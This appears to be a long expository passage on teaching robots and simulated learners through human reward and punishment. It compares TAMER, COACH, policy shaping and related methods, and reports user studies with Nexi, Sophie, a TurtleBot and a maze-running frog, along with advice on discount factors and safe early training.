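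The numbers fit the advantage interpretation less well. A dog that keeps behaving as it always has gets an advantage of zero, yet people punished the unchanged alright dog at least as hard as the good dog that had got worse. Perhaps they had lost patience with a dog that had ignored two episodes of scolding. The experiment is good evidence that people's feedback depends on the learner's policy, but it doesn't show that this feedback is close to an advantage.

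### Policy shaping: counting presses as evidence

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat a press of "good" as a claim that the action was right, rather than converting it into a reward. Their algorithm, Advise, accounts for the trainer's mistakes with one number, the consistency C, which is the probability that a press is correct.

Suppose an action is at first as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, a press will be "good" with probability C and "bad" with probability 1 − C. If it is wrong, the two probabilities change places. By Bayes' rule, each "good" multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each "bad" divides them by the same amount. If approvals outnumber disapprovals by Δ, the probability that the action is right is

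C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and three more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512/0.520, or about 0.985. Only the difference matters, so thirteen approvals and ten disapprovals give the same result as three approvals alone. If the trainer's consistency were 0.55, barely better than chance, a lead of three would give just 65%, and reaching 98.5% would take a lead of 21.

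Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the program has learned from its own experience with programmed reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If that experience favours "stop" over "forward" by 70% to 30%, three approvals of "forward" raise its probability from 30% to 96%. The trainer's influence therefore depends on how much evidence she has supplied, and nobody has to decide how many points a "good" is worth.

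The method has had an easier test than the others. Griffith and colleagues assumed that each press refers to the action just performed, and left delay for future work. They also replaced the human trainer with a program that was given the right action for every state in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. They chose how often it gave feedback and how consistent that feedback was. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the same learner's result without a trainer and 1 was the maximum.

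With correct feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The best competing method, which adds points to the value of approved actions, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55% of the button presses were correct, feedback made almost no difference to Advise's scores, while another method dropped to −2.87 in Pac-Man. With feedback after half the actions and 80% of it correct, Advise was ahead in Frogger, at 0.22 to 0.09, but behind in Pac-Man, at 0.13 to 0.25.

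Advise had been given its trainer's true consistency, which nobody knows in advance for a real person. When Griffith and colleagues set the estimate to 0.55 for a trainer whose true consistency was 0.8, the benefit nearly vanished. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but they warn that too high an estimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare. They also doubt that a single fixed value for consistency will be good enough for people.

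### The same presses under three rules

The three methods respond quite differently to the same presses. In this comparison, the robot has two actions, each press gets full credit for "forward", the step size is 0.2 for TAMER and for the basic version of COACH, and C is 0.8:

| Presses for "forward" | TAMER: predicted reward | COACH: probability of going forward | Policy shaping: probability that forward is right |
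|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| One good | 0.20 | 55% | 80% |
| Three good | 0.49 | 63% | 98.5% |
| Three good, then one bad | 0.19 | 60% | 94% |

TAMER rolls forward every time after a single approval, because 0.20 is higher than the 0 it predicts for stopping. It would switch to stopping after a second disapproval, which lowers the prediction for rolling forward to −0.05. COACH still stops almost half the time after one approval, so the trainer can see and judge both actions. The table doesn't show which method learns fastest, since a designer can speed up COACH with a larger step size. On a physical robot, a larger step also makes each mistaken press more harmful.

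### Nexi and the missing object

Nexi, a wheeled robot at the MIT Media Lab, was the first robot to learn entirely from a trainer's own choice of when to reward and punish. In one earlier project, a robot also learned from demonstrations and programmed reward. In another, the trainer followed a fixed rule about when to press the button. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to train Nexi and published the results in 2013 in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. Knox was the only trainer.

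The trainer held a presentation remote. One button gave +1 and another gave −1. A third switched learning on and off, and a fourth stopped the robot before it hit something. The robot, Nexi, had to respond to an object that the trainer could move around the room. A motion-capture system with infrared cameras tracked the object and helped locate the robot. The state was only the distance and direction from the robot to the object. Nexi could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still.

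Knox taught five behaviours by changing only what he rewarded and where he put the object:

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop just short | 27.3 min | 38.5 min |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 min | 11.4 min |
| Look away | Turn until facing away from the object, without driving forward | 5.9 min | 7.9 min |
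| Toy tantrum | Stay still with the object close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 min | 6.9 min |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away, otherwise stay still | 7.3 min | 16.4 min |

Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds, so the robot could have taken roughly 650 to 1,100 actions in the 27.3 minutes for "go to". That is a lot for a trainer to watch when the task has only two numbers in its state and four possible actions.

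The program predicted the reward for an action by averaging the rewards Knox had given for it in the most similar states. With 25 stored examples of the action, it used the nearest five, and with 100 it used the nearest ten, which limited the effect of any one mistaken press. It also shrank rewards from less similar states towards zero, so that a few early punishments would not make Nexi avoid an action altogether. When two actions had the same predicted reward, Nexi kept doing what it was already doing. It therefore began each training session by choosing an action at random and repeating it until the first press.

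Some sessions failed, nearly always because the program's information about what was happening didn't match what Knox saw. The most common cause was that the object moved out of range of the cameras and the program kept using its last known position. Knox would see Nexi respond badly to the object in front of him and press "bad", and the program would record a punishment for responding to an object at the old position. Knox couldn't tell from the robot's behaviour that this was happening, so he and his colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

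The other cause was that Nexi took a moment to start moving visibly after a change of action, so an action began earlier for the program than for the trainer. The program could then credit a press to the wrong action even when the assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds was right for Knox himself. Knox and colleagues made each action last long enough for him to see it clearly and respond. This made the credit more accurate but also made the robot slow.

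"Go to" worked early on, but the problem with the lost object then held up progress until the alarm was in place. After that, the other four behaviours succeeded in four consecutive sessions and took far less time. The alarm is only one of several possible reasons. By then Knox had half a day's more practice and a teaching strategy that seemed to work better, and two of the four behaviours never required the robot to drive forward. The study shows that this kind of training is possible, but because it had one expert trainer and one day of sessions, it can't show how long the training would take anyone else.

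Knox and colleagues expect similar misunderstandings with any physical robot, but rarely in simulation, where the screen can show the trainer exactly what the program receives. They cite an experiment by Crick and colleagues in which people steered a robot while seeing only what its sensors could detect. These people drove worse than those with a full video view, but the robot learned better from their recordings. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) goes further by showing the trainer the state, action and reward as she teaches, and it has her practise assigning rewards. In one exercise, the demonstration that reaches the target with the largest action gets the lowest reward, −100, because large actions count against the robot, though most people would probably have given it a high score.

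A robot could also signal what it is about to do, so that the trainer could punish a harmful action before it happened. The trainer's reaction time would then matter much less. Knox and colleagues planned to have the robot Nexi do this.

### Two minutes with a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to go forward, go backward, turn either way or do nothing. The program reduced the camera image to coarse measurements of how much pink and orange appeared in each part of the view, which served as the robot's state. The trainer, one of the co-authors, couldn't see these measurements and used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

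The program applied each press to the decision made six steps (0.198 seconds) earlier, which is at the very bottom of the usual range for human delay. To reach further back, it used an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent decisions that lets one press affect many of them. For +1 and −1, the record faded by 5% per step, a half-life of about 0.45 seconds. For +4, it faded by only 0.01% per step, a half-life of nearly four minutes, so a +4 reinforced almost everything the robot had done in the session.

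The robot learned to follow a pink ball, to approach the ball when it was far away and retreat when it was close, and to hide from it by backing off and turning away. It also learned two behaviours made of several parts. To make it travel back and forth between the ball and an orange-topped cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach and turn away from each object separately. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used the ball as a lure, a technique from animal training. The robot already knew how to follow the ball, so the trainer led it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder with no ball in sight.

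Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check that it worked. This is much less time than Nexi took, but the TurtleBot makes about 3,600 decisions in two minutes, more than three times as many as Nexi could make in all of its "go to" training.

With TAMER, the same robot learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the two multi-part ones. It tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones, and it drifted off course between the two objects because it had forgotten part of what it knew about the ball. The lure failed because TAMER spread each reward over the actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so a reward at the cylinder could not reinforce the drive that led there.

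The comparison favoured COACH to some extent, because the trainer was one of its inventors and deliberately taught in ways it was designed to exploit, such as rewarding a behaviour less and less once it was established. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of attempts. The trials do show that COACH can cope with fast decisions and a noisy camera when the trainer knows how it works.

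### Deep TAMER and learning from images

The programs on Nexi and the TurtleBot received a few measurements that an engineer had chosen. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), the learner played the Atari game Bowling using raw images. Its input was the two latest screen images, a total of 51,200 numbers. Warnell and colleagues replaced TAMER's simple model of the trainer with a neural network.

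A network of that size would normally need far more presses than a person can supply. A 15-minute session produced around 1,000. The network's image-processing part therefore learned beforehand, without a trainer, to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers. It then stayed fixed, so human feedback only had to train a small network on top. The program also stored every press and learned from the stored presses repeatedly, about two and a half times as often as new ones arrived.

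Deep TAMER also changed how credit is assigned. The original TAMER compares the press with the weighted sum of its predictions. If every +1 were split between turning and rolling forward in the proportions 0.25 and 0.75, its predictions would settle at 0.4 and 1.2, which gives a weighted sum of 1. Deep TAMER compares the press with each prediction separately, so both predictions would settle at 1, though the one for turning would take longer. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers mean, since a person who presses "good" is judging an action rather than dividing a reward among several actions.

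Nine people each trained the program for 15 minutes after a ten-minute practice session. On average, it outscored its trainers after seven minutes and an expert player after fifteen. In six of the nine cases, it ended up better than its own trainer. Two standard reinforcement learning programs learned nothing useful in the same time, and other researchers had found that such programs still did badly at Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps. The original TAMER, with nine trainers of its own, also failed. The newer program differed from it in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which changes made the difference.

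The assumed delay mattered a good deal. Trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so they pressed two to four seconds after the throw or spin responsible. Knox and Stone had illustrated their method with a bell-like curve of delays that peaks well under a second. With that curve, actions more than two seconds before a press would get about 1% of the credit in total. Warnell and colleagues instead assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely, which gives those older actions just over half. Their program learned better with this wider window than with the other curve, which was tested with eight people.

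The wider window suits a game in which little happens between the throw and the result. A robot arm that makes twenty movements a second would perform up to 76 of them in those 3.8 seconds, and a press would apply almost equally to all of them. Preparation would also be harder, because a simulator can easily supply screens from random play, whereas a real robot would have to move at random for hours to collect its own images.

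### Reading presses against each other

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first methods to resemble the modern practice, now used for language models, of learning a reward model from human judgements and training on its predictions. Research on robot training still refers to TAMER too. For example, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) studies whether a robot's appearance makes people's feedback too positive.

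*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a direct successor to Deep TAMER, changes the meaning of the press again. MacGlashan's virtual dog had shown that people give different feedback for the same behaviour at different times, and *Pref-GUIDE* starts from this problem. It uses recordings from an earlier system, GUIDE, in which 50 people guided learners through three simulated visual tasks: Bowling, a search for treasure, and hide and seek. Each person gave continuous feedback between −1 and 1, for five minutes in Bowling and ten in the other two.

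GUIDE trained a reward model to predict these numbers, much as Deep TAMER does. Ji and Chen found that clips that looked nearly identical often received very different numbers, especially in the two longer tasks. They attribute this to people rewarding a beginner for trying and later expecting it to succeed. The clips alone can't rule out carelessness, which would look much the same.

Ji and Chen think a trainer's standards drift, so they compare each piece of feedback only with others from about the same time. The program takes ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher feedback counts as better, unless the two values differ by less than 5% of the scale, which makes the pair a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, 0.30 and 0.35 tie, while 0.60 beats 0.30. The reward model learns to give the better clip a higher reward.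 If a trainer becomes stricter over five minutes, her later feedback doesn't conflict with her earlier feedback, because the two are never compared. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, which supports their view that standards drift.

After the person left, the learners kept training on the reward model, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the other tasks. For the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, the comparisons worked better than GUIDE's predictions in all three tasks. Across all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure search. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and combined the votes of all 50 models on every pair. This gave the best results throughout, and in the treasure search and hide and seek it beat a reward that experts had written by hand.

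Someone training a robot at home doesn't have 49 other people to outvote her mistakes. She could use the comparisons within five seconds on her own, but they depended on good feedback, and Ji and Chen haven't tried them on a physical robot.

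## How people reward and punish in practice, and what the robot learns from it

TAMER, COACH and policy shaping are based on different assumptions about what a button press means. Most trainers have never heard of these methods and press the button for their own reasons. In the mid-2000s, researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded how ordinary people use reward and punishment and found several habits that don't fit a standard learning program.

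### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It has to mix the ingredients in the bowl, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The kitchen has about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a programmed punishment of −1 and end the episode.

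Players sent a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They could click on an object to make the message about that object. The learning program did not use these clicks, which served only to show the researchers what people meant. Thomaz and colleagues told players that their messages were feedback and that they could not give Sophie orders. Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake she then baked alone. All but one player succeeded.

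Many players rewarded things that Sophie had not done yet. When Sophie faces the shelf and an empty bowl is on it, a reward for the bowl can only mean "take this next", because the robot has done nothing useful with it. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards to the empty bowl or tray. For eight players, fewer than half of their object rewards were for the last object Sophie had used. The interface may have encouraged this, since clicking on a bowl looks a lot like pointing at it, but the players were also going against their instructions.

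Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow. After each action, the program makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, 0.3 is the step size and 0.75 is the discount factor. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf by mistake, and the player gives the bowl +1 to mean "take this next". If all the Q-values are still 0, the value of putting the flour back rises to 0.3, and the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. The next time Sophie is in the same state, it will probably put the flour back again.

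Players also rewarded more than they punished, and on average 69.8% of a player's feedback was positive. Most players already favoured reward in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Several said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. In Q-learning, a punishment changes what the robot does only when it returns to the state where it made the mistake, which can take a long time.

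As players came to understand how Sophie learned, they changed how they taught. The number of rewards per action averaged 0.77 over the session and rose through the first three quarters, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to tail off. Players said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping, even if the robot didn't respond at once. They also noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in jumps. Q-learning looks this way from outside because the results of one attempt often show only in the next. Many players tried object rewards at first, then stopped when they worked out, correctly, that these made no difference. MacGlashan later showed, using a virtual dog, that people's feedback also depends on how the learner has behaved so far.

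### Giving guidance its own button

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal redesigned Sophie to fit these habits by making the robot pause before each action. If the player right-clicked on an object during the pause, the program chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose as before. Reward still came after the action and changed the Q-values as usual. A player who wanted Sophie to take the bowl could now signal this without rewarding the robot's last action.

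Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a second paper with the same main title, tested the guidance button with people who were not experts. The comparison covered 28 players:

| Average per player | Reward only | Reward and guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Failed episodes | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |
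| Failures before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 41% |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 50% |

On a physical robot, seven fewer failures would mean seven fewer resets. The guidance button probably helped because it kept advice about the future out of the reward signal and because it added information, since choosing one of five objects can convey up to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. In a test on a shortened version of the task, guidance from an expert who followed a fixed routine saved less, reducing the number of actions by 39%.

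Sophie also began to show what it was considering. Before acting, it looked for one second at the object involved in each of its equally promising actions, so a long pause meant that several actions were tied. In a comparison of 53 players, the share of guidance given when Sophie had three or more such options rose from 36% to 48%, while the share given when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79% (the two groups overlap at three). The shift is modest, but it means that more of the guidance came when Sophie was less sure what to do.

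After the third change, the robot, Sophie, visibly responded to punishment by reversing its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later paper on the kitchen studies, reports that this sped up learning and helped players feel that the robot wasn't ignoring them. In another version, players could direct a reward at Sophie itself rather than at the situation, and this evened out the amounts of reward and punishment. That fits the idea that some of the earlier positive rewards were encouragement. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had the program treat reward and punishment differently.

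People also shout at a child or a dog that is about to do something dangerous. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER, redesigned for the robot Nexi, that learns from feedback on both past and intended actions.

### How a generous trainer can keep a robot from finishing

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found the same generosity in other tasks. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris or drive the two-hill car, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their programs could not clear ten lines per game.

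TAMER can cope with this because it only needs to rank the actions in each state, but a program that adds up future reward may fail. Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal, and the episode ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal but is more lenient about mistakes, giving an average of −0.6 for each step away. A robot that paces back and forth collects 0.4 every two steps, or 0.2 per step, and can do so indefinitely.

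With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 0.2 per step would be worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. Walking straight to the goal is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³, or about 3.9. With a discount factor of 0.7, the steady income is worth only 0.67 and the walk about 2.5. Pacing is worth slightly more than a steady income if the +1 comes first. Its exact value is then

(1 − 0.6γ) / (1 − γ²)

The robot faces the choice again at every step, and turning back is most tempting just before the goal, where finishing brings only one more reward:

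| Discount factor | Pacing, from four steps away | Walking to the goal | Turning back and pacing, from one step away | Taking the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 3.9 | 19.6 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, walking looks better at the start, but the robot would turn back after three steps. In this example, that happens with any discount factor above about 0.86. To get the robot to finish at 0.99, the trainer would have to press +1 about 20 times for the last step. Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop that earns more reward than punishment. A robot caught in one is doing what the trainer's rewards favor, so a better learning program would only find the loop sooner.

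Their first experiment reused the two-hill car. They took reward models from 19 of its trainers and had a reinforcement learning program practise on each one for 4,000 episodes, with discount factors from 0 to 1. All 19 cars got the worst possible score with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. As the discount factor rose, the cars generally collected more predicted reward and did worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars trained at 1, and all five were going round in circuits.

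But those trainers had originally taught a program with a discount factor of 0, and might have taught differently if they had seen the car going in circles. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people on Mechanical Turk to train a simulated robot frog live. The frog had to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person's frog learned with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped after five visits to the water or 300 moves. The analysis covered 42 trainers.

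Success fell as the discount factor rose. It was significantly lower at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and 1 (p = 0.0006) than at 0, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Trainers adapted to some extent. With a discount factor of 0, all gave mostly reward, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit somewhere in the maze.

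### Removing the end of the episode

The generous trainer's robot avoids the goal because reaching it ends the reward. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by treating the task as continuing. When the frog reached the water, the program treated its return to the start as one more move, after which it could earn more reward. In the four-step example, a robot that keeps walking to the goal and starting again receives +1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted total is 100, compared with 20.4 for pacing. With a factor of 0.7, the totals are 3.3 and 1.1.

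In a task with no ending, generous rewards do little harm in principle. Adding the same amount c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy doesn't change. In a task that ends, the same bonus favours policies that delay the ending. Somebody still has to return a physical robot to the start, but the program can count the trip back as part of the same session.

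Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose, as long as the factor stayed below 1. Results were about equally good at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and 0.99 had the highest share of frogs that reached the water all five times. Results were worse at exactly 1, as one would expect when the total reward of an endless task is infinite.

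A high discount factor also let some frogs learn where the water was, not just which moves the trainer liked. Knox and Stone took the frogs that had learned the task and started them from each of ten squares off the best route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 frogs reached the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the best route two squares from the water. Nine of the 19 frogs at 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. If a robot has a low discount factor, its trainer has to teach it every move, and teach it again when the furniture is rearranged.

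The maze was easier than a real room because the program knew where every move led and recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times between moves. A robot with a camera has far too many states for that, so its program has to concentrate on states it can soon reach. Knox and Stone tested this with a program that planned ahead only from the frog's current position. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a continuing task, the median frog took 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 when the program updated every square.

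They again attribute the problem to generous reward. All values start at 0, and mostly positive reward raises the values of the squares near the frog. Distant squares stay at 0 because the program hasn't updated them, so the frog tends to stay where it is. It would have to reach the water to learn that the trip was worthwhile. Starting with high values everywhere would make the frog explore, but the trainer would then have to watch it do many things she had already punished. With this program, removing the end of the episode made no clear difference to success.

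Punishing everything can also fail. Constant punishment works in an episodic maze with only a goal, because finishing is the only way to stop it. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water was. When falling in also ends the episode, the quickest way to escape constant punishment is to jump into the pit. Across 59 trainers, the continuing task with the full update beat two of the other set-ups in all six comparisons, four of them significant at the 5% level. In the episodic version, the program that planned less thoroughly did somewhat better than the one that updated every square, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits.

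Knox and Stone recommend a low discount factor for present uses. Earlier projects mostly chose their discount factors without explaining why. Programs that learn from programmed reward rarely use less than 0.9, but those that learned from people used 0 (TAMER), 0.7, 0.75 (Sophie) and 0.9. One project used 0.99 for a prosthesis controller, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. At 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps. That is about a third of a second for the prosthesis, but would be 55 seconds for the frog, which moved every 0.8 seconds. An engineer should therefore decide how many seconds ahead a reward should count, and calculate the discount factor from that.

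### Why some trainers do better than others

Knox and Stone's 2009 experiments had already shown a large gap between the best and worst trainers. The maze experiments suggest that part of this gap comes from the set-up. In the episodic maze, within each group, every trainer whose frog never reached the water was more generous than every trainer whose frog did. In the continuing version, with discount factors up to 0.9, more generous reward was associated with success, so the same generous trainer could look bad in the episodic version and good in the continuing one.

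Generous reward may also make a robot lose a good behavior it has already learned. Knox and Stone looked at frogs that completed a perfect run early on under the program that planned only from the frog's position. In the episodic version, seven of nine later relapsed into a worse route, compared with four of 11 in the continuing version. The samples are small (p = 0.09), but the pattern is consistent with trainers being pleased by a perfect run and then rewarding freely.

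These studies leave out trainers who rarely give feedback. Knox and Stone excluded people who gave fewer than two presses per 100 moves, because they counted this as not following the instructions. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a household robot would have to learn from such people too.

### Trainers who stop responding

Cobot was a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and learned from rewards given by the community's members. Isbell and colleagues found that members gave less feedback as they got used to Cobot, and stopped rewarding behaviour it seemed to have learned. Sophie's players gave more feedback over time, perhaps because their sessions were short and their pay depended on the result.

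The effect of silence depends on the learning program. In the maze experiments, the program updated its reward model after every move and counted silence as a reward of 0. With a step size of 0.2, a predicted reward of 1 falls to 0.8 after one silent visit and to 0.11 after ten, if nothing else changes it. The robot may still choose the right action, but a single mistaken punishment is then enough to make it choose another. The version of TAMER used on the two-hill car learned only when the trainer pressed a key, so silence did not lower its predictions. For COACH, silence is the correct response to a settled habit.

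A display can give the trainer a reason to keep giving feedback. Knox and Stone report that in a 2013 study by Li and colleagues, showing trainers either the robot's confidence in its actions or a summary of its past performance changed both how much feedback they gave and how well the robot learned.

The MIT group had tested something similar on Leonardo, a physical robot with more than 20 motors in its face. Eighteen people taught it the names of three buttons and then told it to switch them all on. For half of them, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes and shrugged when it hadn't understood. For the other half, it mostly looked straight ahead and showed what it knew only when asked. Sessions averaged 105 seconds with the expressive version and 176 with the other, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293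 seconds (p = 0.008). The result shows that people can catch a misunderstanding early if the robot makes it visible, which Knox could not do when Nexi's cameras lost the object. It doesn't show that people would have rewarded Leonardo better, because they gave it orders rather than rewards.

### What to tell a trainer before the session

Knox and Stone prepared their trainers with short videos. Each person first steered the frog to the water three times and then practised training it, until it had reached the water twice or made 200 moves. They also promised 25% more pay to the trainers of the best half of the frogs. Everyone got the same preparation, so the experiments can't show how much it helped. Other advice has more behind it:

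| Advice to the trainer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judge what the robot has just done, and use a separate control to show it what to do next | Good for the separate control, which cut Sophie's actions by 55%. Telling people that reward is only for feedback did not stop them using it as guidance |
| Save guidance for moments when the robot hesitates | Indirect. Sophie's gaze led players to do this, but the comparison measured when they gave guidance, not how fast the robot learned |
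| If episodes end at the goal and the discount factor is high, punish steps away from the goal as firmly as you reward steps towards it | Good in simulation. Mostly positive trainers failed under these conditions, but punishing everything can teach the robot to fail quickly |
| Don't give up on punishment because the robot doesn't react at once | Follows from how Q-learning works, and players who realised that their feedback helped gave more of it. Nobody tested the advice itself |
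| Keep rewarding good behaviour if the program counts silence as zero, but let the reward fade if it uses COACH | Follows from the algorithms, without a direct test |
| Don't worry about a slightly late press, and press several times for a stronger signal | True of Knox and Stone's program by design, though they did not test whether saying so helps |
| Do the task yourself and then practise training | Sensible, but without a comparison group |

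The advice about punishment is the hardest to follow because the trainer would have to make sure that no loop the robot could repeat earned more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone think this may be very unnatural for a person. An engineer can make it unnecessary by lowering the discount factor before the session starts.

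## Getting a beginner robot through its first hours

A trainer can follow all of this advice and still have nothing to reward, because a beginner robot moves almost at random and seldom gets near success. It can also damage itself or its surroundings, and somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. *Raising AI*, by Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, describes the same difficulty for learners in general, since many tasks reward only those that are already fairly good at them.

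### What the first success costs

Suppose a beginner succeeds in 1% of its attempts and each attempt takes 30 seconds, including the reset. If p is the success rate, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. That is 100 attempts, or 50 minutes. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so after those 50 minutes it is still only 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 attempts, or about two and a half hours.

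| Success rate | Average time to first success | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 25 hours |
| 1% | 50 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 10% | 5 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| 20% | 2.5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50% | 1 minute | 2.5 minutes |

These times are for a single success, and a learner needs many. The calculation assumes that the robot doesn't improve before its first success, which is about right if it learns only from attempts marked as successes. A trainer who rewards partial progress can shorten this period, but she still has to watch the attempts and do the resets.

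Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% brings the first success 45 minutes sooner, while raising it from 10% to 50% saves only four minutes. A little preparation can therefore save a lot of early work. Most of the methods below raise the success rate. The others protect the robot or reduce the number of resets a person has to do.

### Limits on force, space and tilt

Limits on the robot's movements have to be in place before it makes its first random one. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, to walk without any practice in simulation. The learning program set a target angle for each motor, and a setting called the gain determined how hard the motor pulled towards it. They kept the gains fairly low, which limited the force a bad command could produce. They also smoothed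 the commands with a filter that weakened changes faster than about five cycles per second, because jerky random movements wear out motors.

To keep the robot in its training area, the program ended an attempt when the robot was near the edge and heading outwards. To prevent falls, it set limits of 15 degrees for tilting forwards or backwards (pitch) and 30 degrees for tilting sideways (roll). The program tracked a safety margin:

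margin = the smaller of 15° − |pitch| and 30° − |roll|

The margin is negative whenever the robot exceeds either limit. The policy learned to maximise its predicted reward plus a weight λ times its predicted margin. The program raised λ while the robot kept breaking the limits and lowered it while the robot stayed within them, so nobody had to choose λ by hand.

In simulation, a robot with this rule fell about 40 times before it had learned to walk, compared with more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight led to even fewer falls, but a penalty 100 times as heavy interfered with walking. Finding the right weight takes many complete training runs, which is impractical on a physical robot.

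A learned limit can't prevent the first falls, because the robot has to exceed the limit to learn it. The trainer therefore needs a stop button that works from the start, like the one on Knox's remote for Nexi. Fixed rules also work immediately, but they become more complicated as tasks become more complicated. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that a robot must not hit itself, which needs an exception for clapping.

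Engineers also have to decide how the learner should count an interrupted attempt. If it treats a stop at the edge of the training area as the end of all reward, it will learn that walking well near the edge is worthless. Ha and colleagues therefore included the reward the robot could have expected if it had kept walking. A crash is different because the robot loses time recovering. *ReBound* (2026), a method for fast driving, discounts the value of carrying on according to how long recovery took. Suppose driving on after recovery is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.99 per step, and recovery takes 100 steps. The value after the crash is then 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7. Treating the crash as the end would give 0, while ignoring the recovery time would give about 10 and make crashing look almost harmless.

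### Easier starts and smaller tasks

The coin-tossing robot that had to stop ten centimetres from a box succeeded once in 32 episodes when it started fifty centimetres away. If the trainer starts it at the ten-centimetre mark, it succeeds half the time, because it only has to toss "stop". Once it stops there reliably, she moves the start back to twenty centimetres. The robot again succeeds half the time, because it only has to toss "forward" once and has already learned the rest. Getting a first success at each of the five positions this way takes ten attempts in total on average, compared with 32 for one success from the far end. Making each step reliable takes some extra attempts.

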